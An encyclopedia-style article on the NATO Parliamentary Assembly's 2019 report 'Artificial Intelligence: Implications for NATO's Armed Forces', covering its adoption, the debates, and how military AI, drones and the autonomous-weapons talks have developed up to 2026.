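# "Artificial Intelligence: Implications for NATO's Armed Forces", the NATO Parliamentary Assembly's 2019 report

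## The Assembly, the rapporteur and how the report was adopted

*Artificial Intelligence: Implications for NATO's Armed Forces* is a report by the NATO Parliamentary Assembly, a body of national legislators from NATO countries. The Assembly's Science and Technology Committee adopted it in London on 13 October 2019. Its rapporteur, the member who presents a report to a committee and answers for it in debate, was Matej Tonin, a member of Slovenia's parliament. The report covers what artificial intelligence (AI) could do for allied armed forces, what stands in the way, and how far the allies had got by then. The Assembly's official summary, which it lists as Tonin's *Report on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), gives two main conclusions. The allies that lead in defence technology should invest to keep their lead, and the gap between them and the other allies should stay small enough for their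 forces to keep working together.

The full text (document 149 STCTTS 19 E rev. 1 fin) was not available, so this account relies on the official summary and records of the two debates.

### The Assembly and NATO

The Assembly is separate from NATO, which takes its decisions through representatives of governments. It dates from 1955 and brings together members of national parliaments, whose votes there do not bind NATO or any government. Member parliaments and governments fund it directly, not through NATO's budget. In 2019 it had 266 members from 29 countries, according to *Policy Recommendations of the NATO Parliamentary Assembly* (2020), which the Assembly published with DCAF, a Geneva centre that works on democratic control of armed forces. The size of each delegation depends on the country's population, so the United States had 36 seats, Germany 18 and Slovenia three. Each delegation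 must also reflect the party balance of its parliament, so it includes opposition politicians as well as members of governing parties. Legislators from a dozen associate countries also take part; in 2019 these included Ukraine, Finland and Sweden.

Any influence the Assembly has is indirect. Its members question ministers, officers and researchers, then return to their own parliaments, which vote on defence budgets.

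The Assembly does most of its substantive work in five committees. The Science and Technology Committee has a single sub-committee, on Technology Trends and Security, whose initials (STCTTS) appear in the number of Tonin's report. Committees hear expert briefings, travel to member and non-member countries, and debate their rapporteurs' reports. Together they produce about 15 in-depth reports a year. The International Secretariat, a permanent staff in Brussels, does most of the research and analysis for them, so a report that carries one politician's name is partly the work of officials. Tonin had to defend the text, but it may not reflect his personal view in every line.

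### Reports and resolutions

A report needs the approval of one committee. A resolution is a short list of requests to governments, which a committee adopts and the whole Assembly then votes on in plenary. The Assembly sends it to national governments, national parliaments and the NATO Secretary General, who must reply in writing. Nobody at NATO has to answer a report, and neither kind of text is binding. Members see the Secretary General's replies, and the Canadian NATO Parliamentary Association recorded that the committees went through his comments at the spring 2019 session, which covered the previous year's recommendations.

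Julie Lindhout, a past president of the NATO Association of Canada who wrote about the spring session, says that final reports, like policy recommendations, go to the Secretary General for "consideration and response" (Lindhout, in *Highlights From The NATO Parliamentary Assembly (NATO-PA) Spring Session*). But the Assembly's own description, in the volume from DCAF, mentions a written reply only for policy recommendations, and the Assembly is the better authority on its own procedure.

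The Assembly adopted six resolutions in 2019, all of them on 14 October, the day after the committee's vote on AI.

| Number | Subject | Committee that presented it |
|---|---|---|
| 454 | NATO's founding principles and values | Civil Dimension of Security |
| 455 | Deterrence after the end of the treaty on intermediate-range missiles | Defence and Security |
| 456 | Afghanistan | Defence and Security |
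| 457 | NATO's 70th anniversary and the unity of the alliance | Political |
| 458 | Security challenges from Africa | Political |
| 459 | Cyber security, defence and deterrence | Science and Technology |

None of the Assembly's 2019 resolutions is on AI. The closest is Resolution 457, whose preamble lists "rapidly developing technologies" among the trends that require NATO to keep revisiting its outlook. The Science and Technology Committee put forward one resolution that year, on cyber defence, which grew out of a report by Susan Davis, a member of the US Congress. Unlike the AI report, the resolution makes a demand with a deadline, asking governments to adopt a NATO cyberspace doctrine by the end of 2019.

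The Assembly can take up proposals from sub-committee reports like Tonin's in its resolutions. Gerald Connolly, another US member, wrote a report on NATO's 70th anniversary for a sub-committee of the Political Committee and proposed a centre to help member states strengthen their democratic institutions. The Assembly included that proposal in Resolution 457. It did not do the same with Tonin's two conclusions in 2019. The Assembly as a whole did not ask governments to invest in military AI or to keep the gap between allies narrow, so the Secretary General had no request on the subject to answer.

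### From Bratislava to London

The committee had been looking at AI before Tonin presented anything. In October 2018, 19 members of parliament from 15 allied countries travelled with the committee to San Diego and Silicon Valley, where they met the US Navy, Google, Facebook and the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, an office that brings commercial technology into the armed forces. The Assembly titled its published account of the trip *Artificial intelligence central to all future defence capabilities*. It is unclear whether Tonin's draft used material from the trip.

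Each year, Assembly rapporteurs present draft reports in spring, revise them over the summer, and bring them back in autumn for amendment and a vote. Tonin presented his draft on 1 June 2019 in Bratislava, alongside Davis's on cyber defence and one by the Canadian member Leona Alleslev on anti-submarine warfare. The German delegation gives the most detailed account of the debate in the Deutscher Bundestag's *Frühjahrstagung der deutschen Delegation in der Parlamentarischen Versammlung der NATO* (2020). Tonin told the committee that AI would reach every level and area of military activity. He said the obstacles were the need for more investment, slow innovation, and a shortage of experts. Members then questioned him on autonomous weapons and the protection of personal data.

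The same committee also heard that day from Pavel Zuna, who headed an office coordinating joint research for NATO's Science and Technology Organization. Tonin noted that a quarter of NATO's research budget went on information technology and asked which projects the money paid for. Zuna answered that, as a coordinator, he could not say.

The final debate took place in London on 13 October. AI was one of seven items on the committee's agenda, between a talk by NATO's chief scientist, Bryan Wells, and the report on submarines. The Deutscher Bundestag's *65. Jahrestagung der deutschen Delegation in der Parlamentarischen Versammlung der NATO* (2020) records three speakers on the report besides Tonin: Philippe Michel-Kleisbauer and Jean-Christophe Lagarde of France, and Fabrizio Ortis of Italy. Ortis and Lagarde both raised doubts about regulation. The committee then adopted the report unanimously.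 The vote shows that no delegation found the text objectionable, but it is much weaker evidence of support for any particular policy, because a committee report does not commit any government to spending or legislation.

It is hard to establish what changed between the draft and the final version. The title stayed the same, and the "rev. 1 fin" in the document number suggests one round of revision. The Canadian NATO Parliamentary Association noted that the committee adopted its three reports "following amendments and debate", without specifying which report members amended. The German record of Tonin's London speech includes a warning about China's military AI and a call for governments to explain the importance of AI to their citizens, both missing from the record of his Bratislava speech. However, *NATO PA Weighs 5G, AI, Cyber Impact on Security, Societies* (2019), the Assembly's own news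 item from 1 June, reports that he gave the warning about China in Bratislava too, so points missing from the German record may still have been in the draft. In both speeches he urged the allies to stay ahead and to keep their forces able to operate together, so the main argument seems to have stayed the same.

On the day of the vote, the committee also elected Tonin chair of the sub-committee for which he had written the report. He held no government office at the time, but five months later, in March 2020, he became Slovenia's defence minister and served until June 2022. The report presents the views of a committee of legislators. Readers who know Tonin as a minister may take it for Slovenian government policy, since it is sometimes easier to find under his name than under its title.

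### What the report contains

According to the summary, the report has four main parts. The first covers two uses of AI. One is information and decision support, which is software that sorts data, flags what matters or suggests options to a human commander. The other is robotic autonomous systems, which are uncrewed vehicles and other machines that carry out some tasks without step-by-step human direction. The second part covers technical and non-technical challenges, including the dispute over lethal autonomous weapons systems, which select and attack targets without further human action (states disagree on the exact definition). Much of that dispute concerns human control, the requirement that people understand a weapon well enough, and have enough influence over it, to answer for its use. The third part discusses strategic implications, and the fourth is a "Euro-Atlantic snapshot" of what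 allied armed forces were doing with AI.

The conclusions depend on two more terms. Interoperability is the ability of different countries' forces to exchange data and operate together. The technology gap is the difference in military AI capability between the most and least advanced allies. Tonin worried that this gap could destroy interoperability.

The report appears to be a synthesis of expert opinion and public sources. Neither the summary nor the debates contain any sign of a survey, an experiment or figures that the committee collected itself, and the Assembly's committees normally work from briefings, visits and staff research. The summary includes the claim that "almost all defence experts agree" that AI could affect every sphere of warfare, but gives no count of experts. Such statements are best read as informed opinion in 2019 and checked against what armed forces have done since.

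The summary is authoritative on the date, the outline and the two conclusions, but omits the reasoning. The German records supply much of what Tonin and other members said, though in paraphrase and in translation. The Bundestag published both records in December 2020, more than a year after the events, and the London record at one point mistakenly lists Tonin as a delegate from Slovakia. The Assembly's news item of 1 June is the best source for his exact words, but it quotes him only briefly. The Canadian reports confirm the title and the adoption but do not cover the AI debate. Together, these accounts are good evidence for what Tonin argued in public, weaker evidence for the report's wording, and weaker still for its sources.

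### What "AI" meant to defence planners in 2019

When defence planners spoke of AI in 2019, they mostly meant machine learning. In conventional software, a programmer writes the rules. In machine learning, developers give a program many examples, such as photographs with the vehicles marked, and the program adjusts its internal settings until its answers match the markings. It can then look for vehicles in new photographs. These systems were narrow, so one trained to find vehicles could do nothing else. *Not smart enough*, a paper on European military thinking from the European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR), a think tank, called them "brittle". A task slightly different from the training examples could make them fail. The paper described general AI, which would match human intelligence across many tasks, as science fiction "for now".

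The examples that the committee's members came across in California in 2018 fit this description, because each system did one job on one kind of data. According to the NATO Parliamentary Assembly's *Artificial intelligence central to all future defence capabilities* (2018), Facebook told them about software that automatically detected fraud and terrorist content. A company called Uptake had a contract to help maintain the US Army's Bradley infantry fighting vehicles, with a reported saving of about $23 million a year.

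Tonin's report used the phrase "decision support" in 2019, before general-purpose language models reached a mass public in late 2022. These models take instructions in ordinary words and can write code, summarise documents or carry out a chain of tasks. In 2019 the phrase brought to mind a program that picks a tank out of drone footage or predicts when an engine will fail. Hardly anyone on the committee would have pictured a system that a staff officer could ask to draft the plan.

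## Military uses of AI: the report's expectations and what deployment has shown

According to the Deutscher Bundestag, Tonin told the committee in Bratislava that AI would make analysis much faster and improve decision-making, and that it could make autonomous robots better. These were forecasts, and the records of his two speeches give no example of a fielded system or trial, and no date, for either of the report's two areas, decision support and robotic autonomous systems.

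Berger (2021) gives the fullest account of the two areas in *The Alliance in the loop*, a paper for the NATO Defense College Foundation, a think tank in Rome. Berger credits the report with this division, then lists the benefits of each area without saying which ones Tonin had claimed. The list is a fair guide to what people around NATO expected at the time, though some of it may be Berger's own.

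### From sensor data to a commander's choice

Information and decision support covers several tasks done roughly in sequence, starting with detection. A drone or satellite sends back images, and software marks anything that resembles a vehicle or a gun, usually with a confidence score. Analysts then look at the marked frames instead of hours of footage of empty road.

The next step is to search for what Berger calls "weak signals". A fuel truck on a forest track means little by itself, but if there is also new radio traffic nearby and a road closure on the same night, a unit may be moving in. Different people usually watch those three sources. Software can compare them all at once and put the results on a single map, so that a commander sees them together instead of in a dozen separate reports.

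The last two jobs are closer to the decision. The software suggests options, such as which battery or aircraft could reach a target in time, and estimates the effect of each. It may also try to predict what the adversary will do next.

Predicting an enemy's behaviour is harder than detecting objects in images. Developers can collect plenty of labelled photographs to train a detector, but they have few wars from which to learn how an enemy general behaves. A general who suspects that software is being used to analyse his habits can also change them. The report's expectations about detection were therefore much better founded in 2019 than its expectations about prediction.

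### Speed and quality

The case for speed is clearest with hypersonic missiles, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound, or about 1.7 kilometres a second near sea level. If a radar picks one up 500 kilometres away, the defenders have about five minutes, compared with half an hour for an ordinary cruise missile. Software can shorten the time that staff spend working out what the radar has seen, where it is heading and who should fire, but not the interceptor's flight time.

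The threat from hypersonic weapons was uncertain in 2019. On the day of Tonin's first speech, the US member John Shimkus asked NATO's research coordinator, Pavel Zuna, about progress on them (the German record has "supersonic"). Zuna replied that members should not take all Russian information at face value, because many technical problems remained. Ukraine has since used the US-made Patriot system to shoot down a Kinzhal, a missile that Russia calls hypersonic. But Patriot could engage targets automatically long before the current wave of machine learning, so the interception is evidence for automation in general and only weak evidence for AI.

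Cyberattacks are a better example. An intruder can spread through a network while an analyst is still reading the first alert, and in 2019 commercial security software could already detect unusual traffic and isolate a machine. Berger also lists directed-energy weapons, such as lasers, among the threats that AI would help counter. This is an odd choice because the beam travels at the speed of light, so there is no time to react before it hits.

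The argument about quality was that armed forces collect more data than their staff can read, so they miss good options. Philippe Michel-Kleisbauer, a French member who spoke in London, suggested that AI might open up new options in a crisis. Berger adds that this would require leaders to learn to think in probabilities, which takes training as well as software.

### Maven, a decision-support system in service

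The best-documented system of this kind is the US military's Maven Smart System. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to find objects in drone video, so the detection step was in use before Tonin presented his draft. The later system combines many data feeds on one map and helps staff match targets with weapons. In March 2025, NATO bought a version for its operational command from Palantir, the US company that makes it, six months after setting out its requirements. In May 2025, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, head of the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, said Maven had more than 20,000 active users.

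The number of users shows that soldiers have Maven, but it shows little about whether they make better decisions with it. The strongest evidence on speed comes from Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University, who studied the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps. She reported in 2024 that about 20 people using Maven could match the output of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The comparison relies heavily on exercises and on interviews with the corps, which had spent years developing the system. Better networks and computers also account for some of the difference. Even so, the reported saving in staff is about a hundredfold, so there would still be a gain if the figure were greatly exaggerated.

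Bloomberg reported in 2024 that soldiers in the same corps correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, while Maven did so about 60% of the time, and less than 30% in snow. Newer models may well do better, but on these figures Maven was fast, but its results needed checking. Detection is also the easiest of the jobs described above, and comparable public figures for suggesting options or predicting an enemy's moves are hard to find.

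Neither the summary of Tonin's report nor his recorded remarks anticipate language models, which have since expanded the ways AI can support decisions. NATO revised its AI strategy in 2024 to cover foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind chatbots. *How Large Language Models are Transforming Modern Warfare*, an article from the Joint Air Power Competence Centre, a NATO-accredited body, proposes uses in decision-making and intelligence but describes the military potential as "underexplored". Its argument, like Tonin's in 2019, is about what the technology could do.

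### Robots, and passing work back and forth

Berger wants robotic autonomous systems because they would reduce mistakes by overloaded people, free staff for work that needs more thought, and keep soldiers away from danger.

Berger wants the division of work between people and machines to shift with conditions. For example, a soldier supervising four scouting drones would steer them herself on a quiet day. When shooting starts and she has too much to follow, the drones would fly themselves and alert her only to what matters. If one of them encountered something outside its training, such as a street full of smoke, she would take back control of it.

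For this to work, the system has to detect when the soldier is overloaded and when a task is beyond its own abilities. The soldier also needs a display that lets her understand the situation within seconds of taking over. Berger acknowledges that armed forces would have to rewrite their procedures accordingly.

In London, Tonin cited the Predator, a large American aircraft that a crew flies by remote control, as an example of an uncrewed system. He recalled the reluctance about such aircraft around 2006 and asked whether navies would react the same way. James Henry Bergeron, a political adviser at NATO's maritime command, answered that uncrewed undersea systems were harder to develop and would enter service in about ten years, according to the German Bundestag. Uncrewed surface vessels were in use sooner, and in October 2022 Ukraine attacked Russian warships at Sevastopol with uncrewed boats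 full of explosives.

### Small drones in Ukraine

Small aerial drones, especially first-person-view drones, have the most evidence behind them of any class of uncrewed system. The pilot of a first-person-view drone wears goggles that show the camera's view and flies the drone into the target. Most of the available numbers come from a study by the KSE Institute (2025), a research institute in Kyiv, and an article in The National (2025), an Abu Dhabi newspaper. The study is about what the United States could learn from Ukraine's drones, and the article covers a report on Britain's lack of preparation for drone warfare.

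| Figure | Source | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Drones engaged 80–85% of frontline targets by 2025 | KSE Institute | How many of those targets they destroyed |
| At least 215,000 drone strikes in summer 2025 | KSE Institute | How many drones missed |
| Ukraine can make 10 million drones a year | KSE Institute | How many it has the money and parts to make |
| Drones cause 70% of Russian deaths and injuries | The National | How many of the casualties another weapon would have caused |
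| Ukraine uses 9,000 drones on an average day | The National | How many were for attack and how many for reconnaissance |

If summer means June to August, the 215,000 strikes come to about 2,300 a day, a quarter of the drones Ukraine uses daily. The rest flew reconnaissance, missed, or were jammed, but the totals do not show how many fell into each group. Britain had received 6,000 first-person-view drones in 2025 by mid-November, two-thirds of the number Ukraine uses in a day.

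Nearly all such figures come from people who fly drones, make them or want more of them. Ifri (2026), a French think tank, based its study of Ukrainian war technology on open sources, technical data and interviews, and it thanks soldiers, commanders and developers for their help. Colonel Vadym Sukharevskyi, who warned in Reuters' *NATO armies unprepared for drone wars, Ukraine commander warns* (2025) that the alliance was not ready, commanded Ukraine's drone forces. These people know the subject well, but they also have reasons to stress successes. Published video has a similar slant, because failures such as a lost signal make poor footage. Defense One's *Ukraine isn’t just hurling attack drones; they’re waging real robot warfare* (2025) says such clips give "only a narrow view" of a wider change that includes ground robots.

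Battlefield reports can establish that drones are widespread and kill many soldiers. Admiral Keith Blount, NATO's deputy commander in Europe, spoke in September 2025 of remote and autonomous systems "operated at a scale not seen before", as Janes reported, and NATO (2026) calls drones "a decisive factor on the battlefield". The battlefield reports are much weaker evidence of what would have happened without drones. Mines and artillery slow and pin troops, which makes them easier to hit from the air, so a casualty attributed to a drone may be the result of several weapons. It is also uncertain how far the lessons apply to allied armies with stronger air forces. *Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, treats Ukraine's new methods as something for those armies to examine.

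### How much of this is AI?

A drone that a person steers by video is uncrewed, but it need not contain any AI. The distinction matters for Tonin's forecast because none of the figures in the table separates uncrewed systems from those that use AI. PubAffairs Bruxelles's summary of the Ifri study traces eight phases in four years, from simple reconnaissance tools to weapon systems that are still only "partially AI-coordinated".

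Jamming has been the main reason for adding AI to drones. A first-person-view drone depends on a radio link, and many longer-range drones depend on satellite navigation. The NATO Mountain Warfare Centre of Excellence's *Addressing the impact of Drones on modern warfare* reports a recommendation from JATEC, the joint NATO–Ukraine analysis and training centre, that forces train on the assumption that satellite navigation will fail. One answer to jamming is software on the drone itself. The pilot picks a target on the screen, the software locks on to its image, and the drone steers the last stretch alone even if the link drops. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reported in 2025 that this kind of autonomous navigation raised the share of successful attacks from 10–20% to 70–80%. At those rates, a unit would need one or two drones per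 hit instead of five to ten. This is one of the few estimates of how much AI improves a drone's performance, and it too depends on Ukrainian accounts.

This is a cruder version of human-machine teaming than the one Berger described. Control passes to the drone because the link is about to fail, whether or not the pilot is overloaded. She cannot take it back when the drone meets something unfamiliar, because jamming has cut the connection. Passing control back and forth as conditions change is easiest in a test area with good communications, which Ukraine's front line lacks.

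According to the Snake Island Institute, a Ukrainian research group, units in 2025 wanted only "minimal autonomy" in ground robots for routine resupply and evacuating casualties. They cared more that the robots were easy to maintain and hard to destroy. Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade used a large robot to carry several smaller explosive ones towards the enemy, and human operators controlled the smaller robots.

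These robots support the expectation that machines would keep people out of danger, since a robot that carries ammunition to a trench spares a driver the trip. The protection is incomplete, because drone crews work within reach of Russian weapons and are valuable targets. The expectation that machines would free staff has less support. Matlack, Schwartz and Gill (2025), in a review for the London School of Economics, object that the word "uncrewed" is misleading because each drone depends on many people, and argue that countries should study those people before they study the machines. Ukraine created a separate branch of its armed forces for uncrewed systems, which the Australian Army Research Centre calls the first in the world. It is staffed by pilots, technicians and instructors, so drones have clearly moved soldiers into new jobs, but it is less clear that they have freed any. Thousands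 of video feeds a day could as easily add to mental overload as reduce it, and good measurements are lacking.

The new branch bears out another of Tonin's forecasts. The NATO Parliamentary Assembly quoted him as saying in Bratislava that military robots "could force us to restructure our armed forces" and might even affect the military balance.

### The Assembly returns to the subject

Tonin's recorded remarks do not mention cheap, mass-produced drones, although the threat from drones was already apparent in 2019. That June, Sven Koopmans, a Dutch member, asked Zuna how forces could protect themselves against drones and robots. Zuna said that they would first have to identify the attacking technology reliably and then respond, possibly with the help of radar. In September, drones and cruise missiles hit Saudi Arabia's oil facilities. At the London session, Michael Singh, an American specialist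 on the Middle East, told another committee that NATO had to respond to that attack.

The war in Ukraine changed the Assembly's emphasis. By 2023 the German member Joe Weingarten was citing the war as proof of the importance of autonomous systems, "especially drone warfare", in a report described in the Assembly's *Bolstering NATO’s Technological Edge & Economic Resilience*. The Assembly remained more tentative about AI itself. Its 2024 report on AI repeats experts' view that the technology has "the potential to revolutionise warfare", which is close to the wording of Tonin's 2019 summary.

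In October 2025 the Science and Technology Committee adopted a report on uncrewed warfare, with Sven Clement of Luxembourg as acting rapporteur. The committee had elected him one of Tonin's two deputies on the sub-committee the day it adopted the AI report. Clement's main concern was cost. A long-range attack drone may cost tens of thousands of dollars and a Patriot interceptor costs several million, so a defender can shoot down every drone and still spend far more than the attacker. The NATO Parliamentary Assembly later described the situation as "cheap to attack and expensive to defend" when it announced a 2026 report on lasers and similar weapons, which might make each shot cheaper.

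Clement also said that uncrewed systems let forces without advanced equipment "inflict damage on conventionally more superior opponents", according to the NATO Parliamentary Assembly. Tonin had been right that robots could affect the military balance. He had argued for investment to keep the most advanced allies ahead, but in Ukraine much of the change came from cheap machines that a weaker side could build in large numbers. Clement still wanted NATO to lead in drone technology and drones to complement crewed forces, not replace them.

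## Risks, law and ethics: the report's arguments and the debate on them

Tonin told the committee in Bratislava that legal and ethical questions were paramount for military AI, according to the Deutscher Bundestag. On the record, he said little about how the technology itself can fail. The official summary of his report mentions "crucial technical and non-technical challenges" but does not list them. The three obstacles he described to the committee (money, slow innovation and a shortage of experts) concern how armed forces get AI, not whether it works. The report therefore cannot be credited with a view on any particular technical risk, although specialists were already discussing several in 2019.

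### Unreliable, opaque and easy to fool

Military AI's performance depends on the data used to train it. UNIDIR's *AI in the Military Domain* (2025), a study from the UN's disarmament research institute, warns that poor, scarce or biased data may lead to unpredictable results, including violations of international law. A detector trained on images of tanks in summer fields may miss the same tanks in snow, as Maven often did.

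The study also raises the "black box" problem. A neural network produces its answer from millions of numerical settings rather than rules a person could read. An officer who wants to know why the software marked a particular house usually gets a confidence score but no explanation. After a mistaken strike, investigators would struggle to tell whether the data, the software or the officer was at fault.

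An enemy can also deceive the software. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who writes on military technology, describes one test in *Four Battlegrounds* (2023). Engineers spent six days training a robot's detection software on US Marines who walked around it. On the seventh day, eight Marines tried to reach the robot undetected, and all succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box and one dressed as a fir tree. The software had learned to recognise people walking, so it missed disguises and movements that would have made a human sentry suspicious.

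### What a detector's errors mean for the person checking it

Even when an enemy isn't trying to deceive it, a good detector can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose, in an example not taken from Tonin's report, that drone footage contains 10,000 objects, of which 100 are real targets. The software finds 95 of the 100 targets and wrongly flags 5% of the other 9,900 objects, or 495. The detector is 95% accurate overall, but only 95 of its 590 alerts (about 16%) are right, because ordinary objects outnumber targets by 99 to one.

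The usual proposed safeguard is to have a person check each alert. Checking 590 alerts at 30 seconds each takes nearly five hours. Suppose the reviewer approves every real target and catches nine out of ten false ones, which would be a good performance. About 50 false alerts still get through alongside the 95 real targets, so about a third of the approved targets are wrong. A reviewer who was tired or had come to trust the software would do worse. The reviewer also never sees the five targets the software missed.

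Two changes would help more than looking at the same picture again. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 5% to 0.5% would make about two-thirds of the alerts right. Checking each alert against a different kind of evidence, such as intercepted radio traffic, would also remove many errors, because a shed that looks like a tank on video does not transmit like one. But if only 10 of the 10,000 objects were real targets, fewer than 2% of the original detector's alerts would be right. A test on footage full of tanks is therefore a poor guide to how the software will perform over a mostly civilian town.

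### Did autonomous weapons already exist?

Tonin gave lethal autonomous weapons as an example of a legal and ethical problem. He told the committee in June that they did not yet exist. He said states agreed that people must keep control of them, but were still negotiating what control meant and how to put it into law.

Sven Koopmans of the Netherlands replied that states and non-state groups already had autonomous weapons and were developing more. He asked whether these weapons called for new rules, international agreements or bans. According to the German Bundestag, Tonin doubted that such weapons existed but insisted on human control over them. The Bundestag's account includes no answer on bans.

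Much of this disagreement is about definition. In a 2022 report, PACE, the parliamentary assembly of the Council of Europe, used the Red Cross definition of an autonomous weapon as one that can select and attack targets "without human intervention". Israel's Harpy, on sale since the 1990s, meets this definition. It circles over an area, searches for radar signals and dives on the source without asking its operator. But PACE excluded automatic systems, which carry out a pre-programmed process, and expected autonomous weapons to emerge "in the near future". Koopmans was therefore right under the Red Cross definition, and Tonin was also right if the Harpy counts as automatic.

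Two members of the French parliament, Claude de Ganay and Fabien Gouttefarde, took a similar view to Tonin's in a July 2020 report, which Theatrum Belli reposted as *Les systèmes d’armes létaux autonomes* (2020). They argued that the debate came mostly from confusing autonomy with automation, and they did not want it to hold back defence AI in general. The distinction is hard to apply, since all software carries out some kind of program, and it makes no difference to a civilian standing next to the radar. The Red Cross wording is the better guide for lawmakers because it is based on what the weapon does.

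Koopmans's argument about non-state groups was weaker. In the best-known case at the time, Islamic State dropped grenades from remotely controlled drones in Iraq. Many of the newer Ukrainian drones would also fall outside the Red Cross definition of autonomous weapons, because a pilot chooses the target before the software starts steering. The allies have not yet agreed on how to define autonomous systems, and NATO's plan for them lists "a shared understanding and characterisation" as a goal.

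### What counts as human control

Weapons can be grouped by how much control a person has over each attack. With a human "in the loop", the weapon waits for approval before each attack. With a human "on the loop", it attacks unless someone stops it. With a human "off the loop", nobody can intervene. A proposal made to PACE around 2019 cited this range as a reason international agreement would be difficult.

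On the day of Tonin's first speech, Agnes Vadai of Hungary told the committee she was worried about killer robots. Pavel Zuna, NATO's research coordinator, answered that the alliance was still discussing the question, and suggested that one condition for using them might be a human controller close by. But distance is a poor measure of control. A Predator pilot can call off a strike from thousands of kilometres away, and a soldier standing beside a machine that fires in half a second has no time to stop it.

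Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019), writing for a group of academics who campaign for arms control on robots, found the Dutch government's approach "deeply problematic", especially where civilians are present, because it left a weapon free of human restraint after deployment. They also criticised the opposite approach, doubting that a single strict standard could suit every weapon. Lighter supervision might be enough for a system that shoots down incoming rockets, which has seconds to act and a narrow range of targets, but it would not be enough for a weapon that searches for targets in a city. Matching supervision to the type of weapon is more practical than looking for one definition, but it makes a treaty harder to write, because states would have to agree on the categories as well as the rules.

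NATO was still studying the problem in January 2026, when its Science and Technology Organization published a study of "meaningful human control". According to Nordic Defence Sector's *NATO report on human control in military AI*, the study found broad consensus that such control was necessary and offered a model of how different methods of control interact. GovConExec's *NATO Report Examines Meaningful Human Control in Military AI Systems* adds that the work came from the panel on human factors and medicine. That panel suits the subject, since much depends on how well a tired person can follow what a machine is doing.

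### Should the law come first?

In London, Fabrizio Ortis of Italy asked whether laws were needed before AI was developed. Tonin answered that development was already moving ahead and that no higher authority existed to decide the matter. He said the world was a long way from agreed international rules and could probably reach consensus on only one point, that humans should direct the use of AI and autonomous weapons. He had made a stronger claim in June, when he told the committee that states did agree on this.

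The reply overstates the legal gap. The laws of war already require an attacker to distinguish soldiers from civilians, whatever the weapon. A 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which most allies have joined, also obliges its parties to check whether a new weapon would be legal before they use it. But the protocol leaves each government to review its own weapons and sets no standard for how much human control is enough.

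States discuss such a standard under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose 128 parties decide by consensus. *Report on Activities* (Wareham and Kantack, 2020), written for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, summarised each country's views at the meeting of 13–15 November 2019. There, a month after the Assembly's committee had adopted Tonin's report, the parties endorsed 11 guiding principles. One was that humans must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons. This requires less than human control, because a commander can be responsible for a weapon she cannot stop. The United States preferred the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment". Tonin's cautious wording in October was therefore closer to the negotiating record than his statement in June.

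### The UN talks in 2026

The parties had their best chance of starting treaty negotiations at a review conference in Geneva in November 2026. By the conference's midpoint, 98 states supported a binding instrument, according to the campaign Stop Killer Robots (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). A group led by Ireland had proposed 25 days of negotiation in 2027, with a draft ready by the end of that year.

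Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. On the last night it rejected the word "negotiate" in the final report, according to Løvold (2026) in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. The parties agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", but did not settle whether it would be legally binding. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* that the talks will continue until 2028.

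The allies did not take a common position. The table draws on Bot Mutiny's two summaries of Guardian reporting, *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026) and *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026).

| NATO member | Position in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|
| Belgium | Among seven countries that led the push for a binding treaty, negotiated within a year |
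| France, Germany, Italy | Among 50 states that asked for a strict mandate to negotiate |
| United Kingdom | Did not back the Irish-led statement; had argued before that existing law was enough |
| United States | Opposed a timetable for binding rules; wanted each state to set its own controls |

Tonin was right that human control was the easiest principle to agree on. Seven years later, however, states still had not agreed on a legal duty to maintain it, and the United States, NATO's most powerful member, was among those resisting a timetable for such an agreement.

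### Rules that rivals may ignore

In London, Jean-Christophe Lagarde of France worried that China, Russia and private individuals would not consider ethics when they developed AI, and asked whether there was any point in discussing universal ethical rules. The Bundestag's account does not include a reply.

Newswav's *Fears of helping the enemy are blocking international agreements on AI* reports that the Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, has since called the same difficulty a "prisoner's dilemma". Two rivals might both be safer if they accepted limits, but neither does because each fears being the only one to keep to them. The United States and China declined to sign a declaration on military AI in 2026.

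The history of landmines supports Lagarde up to a point. Most countries joined the 1997 ban, and the trade in mines nearly stopped even though the United States, Russia and China did not join. But in 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave, citing the threat from Russia.

On the other hand, some limits are worth keeping even if a rival ignores them. An ally gains nothing from a weapon that cannot tell friendly troops from enemy troops, and a rule requiring testing would protect the ally's own soldiers first. China and the United States also accept some limits. In November 2024 their presidents agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but the agreement was only a statement, and neither side can check whether the other is keeping to it.

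As an example of how allies were handling ethics, Tonin told the London session that France planned an ethics committee specifically for defence AI. Florence Parly, the armed forces minister, had announced one in April 2019. The committee, which can only advise the minister, started work in January 2020 with a wider remit than Tonin had described, and its first opinion was on technology to enhance soldiers' bodies. In April 2021 it advised France to renounce fully autonomous lethal weapons but accepted weapons with some autonomous functions under human command.

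### Targeting software outside the weapons talks

The UN talks leave out most of the decision-support software in Tonin's other category, because a person still approves each strike. Writing before the Geneva conference, Travers (2026) asked in *Regulating 'Killer Robots'* what a future instrument would mean for "algorithmic warfare" and the protection of civilians.

The best-known case is an Israeli system called Lavender. In April 2024, *+972 Magazine*, an Israeli and Palestinian outlet, reported that the system had marked up to 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. According to the magazine, officers often spent about 20 seconds on a name before authorising a strike, although they knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and said that analysts had to examine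 each target independently. If the officers' account is accurate, a human was in the loop for every strike but had very little meaningful control.

UNIDIR's study concludes that responsible use of decision support could also offer new ways to reduce harm in attacks, for instance if software warned that a school stood next to a target. Whether it reduces harm depends on how much time commanders give their staff to check targets, and a ban on autonomous weapons would not affect that.

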